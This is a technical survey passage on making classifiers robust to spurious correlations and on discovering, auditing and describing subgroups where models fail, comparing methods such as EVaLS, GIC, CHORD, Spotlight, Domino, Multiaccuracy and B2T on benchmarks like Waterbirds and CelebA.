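*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove the last use of group labels. Its method, EVaLS, splits the validation set in half. It takes the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples of each class from the first half and retrains the last layer on them. The high-loss examples stand in for the bias-conflicting group and the low-loss ones for the rest. The paper proves that some choice of cut-offs makes the groups equal in size if the model's raw scores for the two groups follow bell curves and either the curves are far enough apart or the minority's is wider. The proof doesn't give the cut-offs, so the method still has to choose k.

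EVaLS chooses k using the second half of the validation set. An existing algorithm splits each class into two "environments" that differ in how the model's predictions relate to the labels. EVaLS tries several values of k and keeps the one with the best accuracy in the worst environment. On datasets with a strong shortcut, the share of minority examples differed between paired environments by 28.7 percentage points on average, so doing well in both was a fair substitute for doing well in every group. EVaLS reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, compared with 90.4% and 82.0% for AFR.

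The environments were almost useless on the text datasets. The minority share differed between environments by only 0.8 points in the rarer class of CivilComments, and by less than 2 points in two of the three MultiNLI classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues treat these datasets as outside the method's scope, but they knew this because they had group labels. A developer without group labels would still get environments and a recommended k, with no obvious sign that the recommendation was worthless.

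### Guessing the groups more precisely

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, argue that errors are too crude a guide. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier to predict the shortcut feature itself, without being told what it is. It relies on two properties of a shortcut. A shortcut predicts the label well in the training data, and the strength of this link changes from one dataset to another. If s is the classifier's guess about the feature and y is the true label, GIC minimises

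H(y, s) − γ × KL( P_train(y | s) ‖ P_comparison(y | s) )

The first term is small when s predicts the label in the training data. The second, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is large when the same value of s implies something different about the label in a comparison dataset. (This γ is a separate constant from the one in AFR.)

In Waterbirds, a water background means a waterbird 85% of the time in the training set but only 22% in the validation set, so the background satisfies both conditions. A real feature such as webbed feet should indicate a waterbird equally often in both sets. The comparison data can be a validation set, unlabelled test images or a deliberately uneven resample of the training data. If its groups have the same proportions as in training, the second term doesn't help and GIC relies on what an ordinary model can infer. Ordinary validation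 sets usually have nearly the same proportions as the training set, although Han and Zou report good results on CelebA and CivilComments, where the difference is small.

Han and Zou's comparison of GIC's groups with error-based groups is clean because it keeps the rest of the training the same. They tried four ways of training on the inferred groups. When the comparison data had labels, GIC's groups always gave higher worst-group accuracy than groups inferred from an ordinary model, by 0.3 to 4.6 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 to 8.8 on CelebA. Without those labels, GIC's groups did better in seven of the eight comparisons and worse in one, on Waterbirds. Han and Zou still used a validation set with group labels to decide when to stop training.

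Most of the people GIC put in the wrong group on CelebA were women with short hair, whom it placed with the men. The rest were men with long hair. The feature it found seems closer to hair length than to gender. The model's shortcut may also be closer to hair length, in which case "gender" is only the researchers' approximate name for it.

### From errors to the geometry of embeddings

Work from 2025 and 2026 examines where examples lie in the embedding space. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares each example's distance from the average embedding of its own class with its distance from the nearest average of another class. If a model relies heavily on the background as a shortcut, a waterbird pictured on land should lie closer to the landbird average than to the waterbird average.

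They prove this for a simple model of the data. If a fraction ρ of the examples fit the shortcut and the shortcut feature is B times as strong as the real one, the distances separate the bias-conflicting examples perfectly when (2ρ − 1) × B² > 1. With ρ = 0.95, the shortcut has to be only about 5% stronger than the real feature, but with ρ = 0.75 it has to be about 41% stronger. A weaker shortcut does not show up in the distances, even though it may still affect the model.

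In effect, NSF replaces the network's own errors with those of a cruder classifier built on the same embeddings, which assigns each example to the class with the nearest average. That classifier would misclassify any example that lies closer to another class's average than to its own. NSF then adjusts the embeddings to shrink the differences between the two parts of each class and retrains the last layer on equal numbers from both.

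Largely the same team later extended this to several networks at once. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, start from the observation that a shortcut may be hard to see in one network's embeddings and obvious in another's. Their method, CHORD, works in three steps:

1. Several networks with different training each divide every class into typical examples and outliers, using the same distances.
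2. CHORD tests each division in the embeddings of the model under repair. It shrinks the differences between typical examples and outliers, and keeps an outlier only if this moves it back to its own class.
3. It combines the surviving examples from all the networks and retrains the last layer, with half of each batch drawn from them.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, as the papers report it. "Tuning" means that the researchers used group labels only to choose settings.

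| Method | What it uses | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | Tuning | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | Training loss | Tuning | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | Training errors | Tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| AFR | Held-out predictions | Tuning | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
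| EVaLS | Held-out loss | None | 88.4 | 85.3 | – | – |
| GIC, best labelled version | A comparison dataset | Tuning | 86.3 | 89.4 | – | 72.5 |
| NSF | Distances | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| CHORD | Distances in several networks | None | 93.1 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Group DRO | Group labels | Training and tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

CHORD beats both Just Train Twice and AFR on all four datasets, but the comparison is not quite fair on Waterbirds and CivilComments. CHORD retrains on the validation set, where half of each Waterbirds class is bias-conflicting, while AFR had to use a slice of the skewed training set. Given what Hill and colleagues found about group balance, this probably accounts for some of CHORD's lead on Waterbirds. Its lead of more than 11 points on CivilComments also deserves some caution because, as Hill and colleagues point out, researchers use two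 versions of that dataset. One version merges all the demographic identities into a single feature, and Just Train Twice and AFR used the other. The CHORD paper states that all the methods in its comparison used the same group definitions.

CelebA is a better test because its training and validation sets have similar proportions, and CHORD's lead over AFR there is 7 points. The paper also reports CelebA results for versions of CHORD that use errors instead of distances. Retraining directly on a balance of errors and correct examples gave only 44.4%, slightly worse than ordinary training. Adding CHORD's test for outliers that return to their class raised this to 82.3%, and adding the errors of simple classifiers on the other networks' embeddings raised it to 84.5%. The full method with distances reached 89.1%. So the errors contained most of the useful information, but they were mixed with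 so much else that they needed filtering.

Replacing all the other networks' divisions with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.1% to 75.3%, so those networks do contribute to the improvement. But the random version still did far better than ordinary training, so a large part of the improvement comes from the model's own embeddings and the filtering.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, start from the model's confident correct answers instead. They use an image-generating model to break each picture into separate concepts, train a simple classifier on these, and look for the concepts that most influence this classifier when it is confident and correct. They object that methods based on a model's behaviour don't show whether the feature they suppress corresponds to a real-world factor such as colour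 or gender. The objection is fair, but using confident correct answers also has a drawback. The shape of a bird's beak may strongly influence these answers too, and the score that ranks the concepts has no term to distinguish it from the background. Errors are more useful here because a real feature rarely points to the wrong class.

### What a successful repair proves

A higher worst-group accuracy is good evidence that a method gave more weight to useful examples, but little evidence of what those examples have in common. The swap test and the results of Hill and colleagues both suggest that any set with a similar mix of groups would have worked, and for Waterbirds that mix included many images with the expected background. A developer who saw only the improvement could not tell how much of it came from correcting for the backgrounds and how much from correcting for the shortage of waterbirds.

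The CHORD paper tested its method on recordings of actors expressing six emotions, grouping the actors in five ways: by sex, by race, by age (in two ways), and by sex and race combined. Worst-group accuracy improved under all five groupings, from 59.6% to 67.0% on average. The paper presents this as support for robustness across several groupings, and states explicitly that it is not evidence that the method recovered each bias separately.

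Measuring the improvement also requires group labels, even when the repair itself doesn't. The researchers could report worst-group accuracy because their test sets record the groups. A developer who doesn't know what shortcut the model uses can measure only average accuracy, which these repairs usually lower.

Knowing one of a model's biases can also mislead, because the model may have others. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by Zhiheng Li and others that Ghaznavi and colleagues cite, found that mitigating one shortcut can amplify others. That paper's dataset, UrbanCars, has a second shortcut that the group labels leave out. Group DRO, which trains on those labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.1%. Just Train Twice, which uses them only for tuning, reached 79.5%, and EVaLS, which doesn't use them, reached 82.1%.

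Ghaznavi and colleagues then built a dataset to study this. Each image has an object to classify at the top and a coloured digit or piece of clothing at the bottom, so a model can use the lower picture's colour, its type or both as shortcuts. They retrained the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, but defined the groups by type alone. When colour matched the label 95% of the time, worst-group accuracy was about 35% lower than with groups defined by both colour and type. EVaLS, which had no labels for either shortcut, did better than retraining with groups defined by type alone. After repairing a bias found in a model's errors, a developer should therefore check the repaired model's errors too.

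## How are errors grouped into subgroups where the model fails?

The repairs in the previous section don't show what a model's errors have in common. To find out, a developer has to group the errors, and slice discovery methods try to do this automatically.

### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues define the problem formally. The input is a trained classifier h and a set of labelled examples that it was not trained on. The output is a list of slicing functions, each of which takes an example and its label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if it does not. The function needs the label because a slice such as "waterbirds on land" depends on it. The model underperforms on a slice S if

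accuracy of h inside S < accuracy of h outside S − ε

where the developer chooses ε. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10 percentage points in their experiments. Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, use a similar condition based on loss, where the average loss in the slice has to exceed the average over all the data by ε.

This condition is too easy to satisfy on its own. As Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, one could call any imperfect classifier unfair to the people it misclassified. Accuracy on that set is 0%, but the developer learns nothing from it. A slice must therefore also be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept a person can understand. There is no agreed formula for coherence, and the methods differ mainly in what they use instead. Most assume that similar inputs lie close together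 in an embedding and look for compact groups there.

A useful slice should also contain the examples the model gets right. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would suggest that the model fails on all such photographs.

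A slice that meets both conditions may still not come from a shortcut. Eyuboglu and colleagues distinguish three causes. A correlation slice consists of bias-conflicting examples, such as pneumothorax patients without a chest drain. A rare slice has too few training examples, and a noisy label slice has many wrong labels. Slice discovery methods can fail to distinguish the three.

### From an embedding to clusters

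Plumb and colleagues describe the existing methods by how they embed the inputs, whether they compress that embedding to fewer dimensions, and what shape they assume the groups have. The usual shape is a Gaussian cluster, which is densest at the centre and thins out with distance.

Many methods use embeddings from the last hidden layer of the model under study, which places inputs close together when the model processes them similarly. That layer may lack details the classifier doesn't need, so some methods use an outside model instead. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions, gave better slices of photographs than the classifier's own layer. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on a shortcut has to represent it.

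The simplest way to use an embedding is to cluster the data first and look at the errors afterwards. GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), does this for one class at a time. It compresses the activations of the model's last hidden layer with UMAP (a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points close together) and divides each class into clusters. It chooses the number of clusters by comparing how close examples are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one. Standard clustering often missed small groups, on which models frequently fail, so GEORGE splits the clusters further and filters out the spurious pieces. A developer can then compare the model's accuracy across clusters. Sohoni and colleagues also used the clusters in place of group labels for group DRO.

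Clusters in a model's last hidden layer can be expected to match its errors because its predictions depend only on that layer. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water were distributed identically there, the model would misclassify the same share of each. In the worked example, it misclassifies 60% of waterbirds on land and 2% of those on water, so the two groups must differ in that layer. A larger gap in accuracy means a larger difference.

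The only difference this guarantees is that more of the land photographs lie on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary, which the errors already show. The groups might not form separate clusters. On a dataset of faces, *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) found that GEORGE's three worst clusters each mixed different camera angles, lighting conditions and obstructions. GEORGE can also cluster examples by their position relative to the decision boundary, which adds some information about the loss.

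### Searching for regions of high loss

Spotlight, the method that d'Eon and colleagues propose, uses the loss from the start. It moves a round region through the model's last hidden layer until the region covers examples with a high average loss. An example at position xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the region and a larger τ makes it narrower. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. Spotlight then looks for the μ and τ that maximise

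Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Without the minimum size S, the region could shrink to the single worst example. The team set S to 2% of the data for images and 5% for text and film ratings. The search starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and gradually narrows it. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and starts again.

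For a model that predicts gender from faces, the first five regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black people in poor lighting, and Asian people. For Amazon reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English sentences consistently classified as negative. A region can include examples from several classes, whereas GEORGE subdivides only one class at a time.

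Average loss combines how often a model is wrong with how confident it is. Suppose a model always gives the two classes equal probability in one region, so its average loss there is −log 0.5, or 0.69. In another region, it gives the true class a probability of 0.99 for 90% of the examples and 0.01 for the rest, for an average loss of 0.47. Spotlight would select the uncertain region, although only the other one contains confident errors. Similarly, on film ratings, the first region Spotlight found consisted mostly of action and adventure films about which the model was highly uncertain.

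Yu and colleagues object that methods like these pursue coherence only indirectly, and they make it an explicit part of the objective. Their method, MCSD, links each example to its k nearest neighbours in an embedding from an outside model. Let qᵢⱼ be 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice is then

(1/|S|) Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs in S

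which is the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. The name comes from the idea that data tend to lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space. The straight-line distance between two examples can cut across this surface, but a chain of neighbours follows it.

To check the measure, the team divided CelebA by hair colour, by gender and by both. Compactness rose every time they moved from a broader group to a narrower one, as a measure of coherence should. Variance, which uses straight-line distances, sometimes wrongly showed the narrower group as less coherent.

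MCSD gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σ wᵢ ≤ αn

where n is the number of examples, α is the largest share of them that the slice may contain, and λ sets the importance of coherence. An invented case shows the trade-off. With λ = 0.5, a misclassified photograph with a loss of 3 and no links to the slice adds 3 to the total. A correctly classified photograph with a loss of 0.05 and eight links adds 4.05, so MCSD prefers it. This can be desirable, because the slice then includes some of the examples that the model gets right.

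MCSD needs only a loss, so it also works on models that are not classifiers, such as object detectors. But like Spotlight, it always returns a slice, even if the model has no systematic failure, so the developer has to check that the slice's loss is meaningfully above average.

### Adding predictions to the clusters

Another approach is to take the errors into account when clustering the data. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending each example's loss to its embedding and then using an ordinary clustering method often failed, probably because the many other numbers in the embedding outweighed the loss.

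Their method, Domino, models the embedding, the label and the prediction together. It assumes that each slice has its own Gaussian cluster of embeddings, its own mix of labels and its own mix of predictions. If zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ its label and ŷᵢ the predicted class, Domino maximises the log-likelihood

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where Sⱼ is slice j. It does this by alternating between two steps. It assigns each example to the slices in proportion to how well they fit it, and then re-estimates every slice from its members.

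The exponent γ is the error weight. At 0, Domino would ignore labels and predictions and cluster only the embeddings. Larger values favour slices with a uniform kind of error, possibly at the expense of coherence. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, a large value that is easy to justify because the embedding can otherwise outweigh the prediction. Suppose two slices contain only waterbirds, and the model calls 90% of slice A and 30% of slice B landbirds. If the model calls the waterbird in a new photograph a landbird, that prediction favours slice A by 3 to 1 with γ = 1 and by about 59,000 to 1 with γ = 10. Domino compresses large embeddings to 128 numbers, and small differences across so many numbers add up. If the photograph lies at the centre of slice B, and the centre of slice A is only 0.42 standard deviations away in each of the 128 dimensions, the embedding favours slice B by about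 80,000 to 1, so the prediction would hardly matter with γ = 1.

Domino fits 25 slices and returns the ones in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels. In the worked example, all the photographs on land show waterbirds, but the model predicts "waterbird" for only 40% of them, so this slice would rank high. A slice with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, all misclassified, would score zero because the two mixes would be identical. Domino makes such slices less likely by starting from groups in which nearly all the examples have the same label and the same prediction.

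For correlation slices, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that sorting examples by label and prediction, without clustering, could work better than Domino. If a strong shortcut causes most of the errors, most waterbirds that the model calls landbirds will be on land, so sorting already groups them together.

Domino uses only the predicted class, so an error at 0.51 confidence counts the same as one at 0.99. PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, uses the confidence itself. For the images of one class, it compresses the model's last hidden layer to a two-dimensional map. Each image then has three coordinates: its two positions on the map and the probability that the model gives to the true class, multiplied by a weight. As in AFR, this probability is low for confident errors and high for confident correct answers. Because there are only two other coordinates, they are much less likely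 to outweigh the confidence.

PlaneSpot fits Gaussian clusters to these points and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. If the clusters in the worked example matched the backgrounds, the land cluster would score 0.6 × 30 = 18 and the water cluster 0.02 × 19 = 0.38. This formula keeps tiny clusters from dominating the list, since a cluster of three points, all of them errors, would score only 3. However, a two-dimensional map may merge groups that are separate in the full embedding.

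### Clustering only the errors

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, set aside the correct predictions entirely. Their method, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, applies to concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts a list of human-readable concepts, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then computes its answer from these predictions alone. An error in the answer therefore usually comes from an error in the concepts. CB-SLICE works in three steps:

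1. It looks for the concepts that most affect the model's wrong answers. For each misclassified validation example, it sets one concept to absent and then to present, and measures how far the class probabilities move.
2. It clusters the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, using Gaussian clusters. Two extra terms in the objective favour slices whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts, so that each slice tends to collect one kind of misreading.
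3. It changes the concepts again, but this time measures how far each change moves an example out of its slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords.

In step 1, if c is the model's probability that a concept is present and ŷ its original class probabilities, the score is

T = (1 − c) × KL(ŷ with the concept absent ‖ ŷ) + c × KL(ŷ with the concept present ‖ ŷ)

where KL is the same measure of difference between distributions as in GIC. This formula has an awkward consequence for confident errors. Suppose that a model wrongly gives a concept a probability of 0.99. Setting the concept to present barely changes the answer, and setting it to absent may change the answer a lot but counts for only 1% of the score. A concept that the model gets wrong with near certainty can therefore score lower than one about which it is unsure. CB-SLICE averages the score over all the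 errors in a class, so the concept may still make the list if the model is less sure of it elsewhere.

One slice that CB-SLICE found on Waterbirds contained landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds. The slice's keywords indicated that the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the birds with that annotation are waterbirds. The model still classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone, which is the usual explanation for errors on this dataset, did not determine whether it failed. The errors came from the combination of a misjudged size and a lake in the background.

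Some slices had only correctly predicted concepts. In a task that involved adding pairs of digits, the researchers coloured red 90% of the images showing two ones. In the images that were not red, the model read both digits correctly but gave the wrong sum, because it had rarely seen two ones that weren't red in training.

CB-SLICE can identify only the concepts on its list. For Waterbirds, the list had 112 annotations of the birds plus the background, so someone had already thought of the background as a possible cause. Without the background on the list, the errors might still have clustered, but no keyword could have described the reason. CB-SLICE also requires a concept bottleneck model. If the developer uses another kind of model, CB-SLICE diagnoses a substitute that may not share the original model's shortcuts.

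Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GH-ESD* that neither clusters nor combinations of tags capture failures that depend on relations between objects, such as one object blocking the view of another. In their method, a language model writes hypotheses about where errors occur, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a second model scores how well each object in the images fits them. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. The test uses the steepest trend in any stretch of the data, and a stretch may contain as few as five objects, so some hypotheses could pass by chance.

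### What changes if only confident errors count

None of the six slice discovery methods from GEORGE to CB-SLICE uses a confidence threshold. A developer could add one by deleting everything except the high-confidence errors before the grouping starts, but this affects the methods very differently:

| Method | What it uses | If only confident errors remain |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Embeddings, optionally with some information about the loss | It still forms clusters but has no error rates to compare |
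| Spotlight | Loss | All the losses are high, so the most extreme ones decide the region |
| Domino | Labels and predicted classes | With two classes, these only distinguish the two directions of error |
| PlaneSpot | Confidence in the true class | The confidence coordinate is almost constant |
| MCSD | Loss and nearest neighbours | It mostly finds the densest group of errors |
| CB-SLICE | Errors and concept scores | It works as before, but with fewer examples |

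Konforti and colleagues suggest that CB-SLICE benefits from using only errors because correct examples then can't obscure the failures. But Plumb and colleagues' zebra example shows that a dense group of errors may lie where most of the data lie, and you can't tell without the correct examples. Using only errors may also leave too few examples to cluster. The worked example has only 28 confident errors, which is far too few to fit 25 slices in 128 dimensions.

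Keeping all the examples and changing what counts as an error is usually better. In Spotlight, for example, a developer could replace the loss with 1 for a confident error and 0 for everything else, so that the search maximises the share of confident errors in a region. In the worked example, the model's error rate is 30 times as high on land as on water (60% against 2%), but its rate of confident errors is 114 times as high (48% against 0.42%), so the region on land would stand out more clearly.

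A high threshold also raises the share of label errors. D'Eon and colleagues found that almost all the Amazon reviews with the highest losses had the wrong label. One called a CD "a waste of money" but had a rating of four or five stars. The most extreme errors in the face dataset had no obvious pattern. Grouping helps because scattered label errors rarely fill a whole region, although label errors that share a cause can.

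### Auditing with a second model

Research on fairness has a more theoretical version of the same search. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, consider a model that outputs the probability f(x) that an input belongs to class 1, where the true label y is 0 or 1. The difference f(x) − y is called the residual. It is close to 0 for a confident correct answer and close to 1 or −1 for a confident error. The model is multiaccurate if

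E[c(x) × (f(x) − y)] ≤ α for every c in C

where E is the average over the data and C is a collection of test functions. A test function can be as simple as 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else. C also contains the negative of each such function, so the condition limits errors in both directions. For a subgroup, the left side equals its share of the data times its average residual, which means that a small subgroup can have large residuals without violating the condition.

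To audit a model, Kim and colleagues fit a second model to the residuals on labelled validation data. If the second model's output correlates with the residuals by more than α, it has found a region where the first model is systematically wrong. The search can find only subgroups that the second model can express. A decision tree that checks at most five conditions, like the one they used on income data, can't isolate a group that takes six conditions to define. The second model can't be allowed to express every possible function, because the first model would then need the correct answer for every input to pass the audit, and no small sample can provide that. Allowing more functions also requires more data, or the second model will start to fit noise.

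The audit can miss a bias if its tests don't pick out the affected group. The imaginary Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background is calibrated for each background, so its residuals average zero on both land and water. It therefore passes every test based on the background, even though the background is its shortcut. The audit can find the bias only with a test that picks out waterbirds on land. This group is only 56 of 4,795 images, so even with an average residual of −0.98, it violates the condition only if α is below about 0.011.

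Kim and colleagues tried the audit on a network that predicts gender from faces. The network was 98.4% accurate on test images from CelebA. On a different set of faces, balanced by gender and skin tone, it misclassified 9.9% of faces overall but 39.8% of dark-skinned women. The second model, which looked for these errors, was given 855 labelled faces and no information about race or skin tone. In the first round, the faces on which it detected the largest errors were women, both Black and white. After the method corrected the predictions and repeated the audit, the top faces were all dark-skinned women. After five rounds, the error rate for dark-skinned women had fallen to 12.5%.

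The second round is the more impressive result because the residuals contained information about gender, which was the label, but did not directly record skin tone. The inputs to the second model came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Kim and colleagues also tried taking the inputs from the classifier's own layers, which did slightly worse overall. They suggest that the classifier may have kept less information about features such as skin tone.

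In this experiment, the second model fitted the slope of the loss instead of the plain residuals, which gives confident errors much more influence. If the true label is 1, the size of this slope is 1/f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of that label. The size is about 1.1 when f(x) is 0.9, 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.1. Above 10, a smoother formula limits the effect of outliers. The audit therefore concentrates on confident errors without a threshold and keeps the correct examples in the data for comparison.

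### How hard it is to find the worst subgroup

The second model may fail to find a biased subgroup even if it can express that subgroup. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race. Auditing each attribute alone finds nothing wrong, but the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man.

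Checking every combination solves this problem for two attributes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no attributes, d. The data needed to measure them all grows only in proportion to d, so the main obstacle is computing time.

Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find an unfairly treated group in a reasonable (polynomial) time, even if the groups are just combinations of yes-or-no attributes or lie on one side of a straight boundary. For false positives, an auditor looks for a group whose false positive rate differs from the overall rate, with the difference weighted by the group's size. This is equivalent to a prediction problem in which the auditor takes all the examples whose true label is negative, marks those that the model wrongly accepts, and looks for a rule that predicts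 the marks better than chance. The prediction problem is known as weak agnostic learning, and it is hard in the worst case even for simple rules.

This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training methods often solve learning problems that are hard in theory. The proof works in both directions, so a method that learns well on a particular dataset can also audit well on it. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to audit for groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on crime. But an audit that finds nothing doesn't rule out a biased subgroup, even one that the second model could have expressed.

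The proof covers false positive rates and acceptance rates but not multiaccuracy, which is less closely connected to learning. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) shows that a weak agnostic learner is enough to find violations of a stricter condition, calibration within every subgroup. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a learner may not be necessary for multiaccuracy. It proves that a model can pass every test in a collection while its predictions contain no usable information about the labels, even though one function in the collection has a correlation of 1/2 with the labels. For a yes-or-no function, that correlation means being right 75% of the time.

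Calibration rules this out. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a model that is calibrated overall and passes every test in the collection is at least as accurate as the best function in the collection. The imaginary Waterbirds classifier is calibrated overall and passes every test based on the background, which guarantees only that no other rule based on the background is more accurate.

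## How is a group of errors described in words?

Most slice discovery methods return a list of examples, and someone still has to work out what the examples share. This may be easy with a few photographs of birds on land, but it is much harder with chest X-rays or online comments. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that manual inspection is slow and prone to confirmation bias. With a description in words, the developer also knows what to do next, such as which photographs to collect or which feature to change in a test.

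### Phrases that lie close to a slice

Domino gets its descriptions from the embedding it uses to form slices. CLIP embeds text as well as images, and its training places an image close to captions that fit it, so Domino can compare a phrase directly with a group of photographs. It does this in four steps:

1. It embeds a large collection of candidate phrases.
2. It averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, giving more weight to those that clearly belong there.
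3. It subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class.
4. It returns the phrase t with the highest value of z_t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class).

Here z_t is the embedding of the phrase, and the two averages come from steps 2 and 3. The dot product is large when the phrase's embedding points in the direction in which the slice differs from its class. Without the subtraction, the highest-scoring phrase for a slice of waterbirds on land might be "a photo of a waterbird", which the developer already knows.

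The phrases can come from outside the dataset. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Eyuboglu and colleagues put "a photo of" in front of each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. For CelebA, they wrote thirty templates with blanks, had a language model fill them in 100,000 ways and kept the 10,000 most plausible results. For medical data, they used physicians' reports. For example, when one of their seizure detectors did badly on young patients, Domino returned reports that mention young age.

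On photographs with planted slices, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first for 41% of the correlation slices and in the top ten for 55%. The figures were 35% and 57% for rare slices, and 39% and 49% for slices with noisy labels. These results are far better than chance, since there were thousands of phrases to choose from. But a developer who doesn't know the answer has to pick from the list, and more than 40% of the time the right name isn't in the top ten.

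The description step also doesn't use the errors. It compares the slice with the rest of its class, so the description can reflect a difference unrelated to why the model fails.

### Captions and keywords

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, object that a fixed list of phrases limits the search to biases that someone has anticipated. (Ten thousand common words are not much of a limit, although single words leave out phrases like "bamboo forest".) Their method, Bias-to-Text or B2T, takes its words from descriptions of the misclassified images. For each class, a captioning model writes a sentence about every validation image that the classifier got wrong. A keyword program then picks up to 20 words or short phrases from the captions, and CLIP scores each keyword a by

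score(a) = sim(a, wrong images) − sim(a, correct images)

where sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword's embedding and those of the images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Both sets of images come from the same class. A word like "bird" fits both about equally well, so its score is near 0.

The worked example from the first section shows what the score measures. In that example, the model misclassified 30 of the 50 waterbirds on land and 19 of the 950 on water. Suppose that "forest" has a similarity of 0.24 to every photograph on land and 0.18 to every photograph on water, and that "bird" has a similarity of 0.25 to all of them.

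| | Share on land | Average similarity to "forest" | Average similarity to "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 wrong images | 61% | 0.2167 | 0.25 |
| 951 correct images | 2% | 0.1813 | 0.25 |
| Score × 100 | | 3.5 | 0 |

(The published scores go up to 7, which is impossible for a difference between two cosine similarities, so they are presumably multiplied by 100 as well.)

In this example, the score for "forest" is the gap between the two shares, 59 percentage points, times the gap in similarity, 0.06. A low score can therefore mean that few of the errors have the feature or that CLIP barely recognises it, so ranking biases by score is risky. On blond people in CelebA, the classifier was 86% accurate overall. "Man" scored 1.22 and "player" only 0.42, but accuracy was lower for "player" (28%) than for "man" (38%).

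B2T uses all the misclassified images, whatever the model's confidence. If it used only the 28 confident errors in the example, 24 of which are on land, the score for "forest" would rise from 3.5 to 5.0.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the scores of keywords for waterbirds and the model's accuracy on the matching subgroups, as evidence that the score reflects the severity of a bias. This is weaker evidence than it looks because their "accuracy" here is an AUC that measures how well an image's similarity to the keyword separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones. The score measures nearly the same thing, so the two would correlate strongly whether or not the keyword named the cause of the errors.

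### What the keywords revealed

B2T recovered the known biases in CelebA and Waterbirds and suggested some new ones. The table shows some of its keywords, with accuracies in per cent.

| Images | Keyword | Score | Accuracy on the class | Accuracy with the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond people (CelebA) | man | 1.22 | 86 | 38 |
| Landbirds (Waterbirds) | ocean | 3.41 | 90 | 44 |
| Wardrobes (Dollar Street) | cave | 1.83 | 61 | 0 |
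| Stethoscopes (ImageNet) | baby | 1.23 | 69 | 24 |
| Ants (ImageNet) | flower | 1.03 | 30 | 21 |

The keywords usually name the examples on which a shortcut fails, not the shortcut. For example, "man" appears for misclassified blond people because the classifier associates blond hair with women. A developer has to infer the shortcut from the keyword, which is easy for "man" but harder for a word with no obvious opposite.

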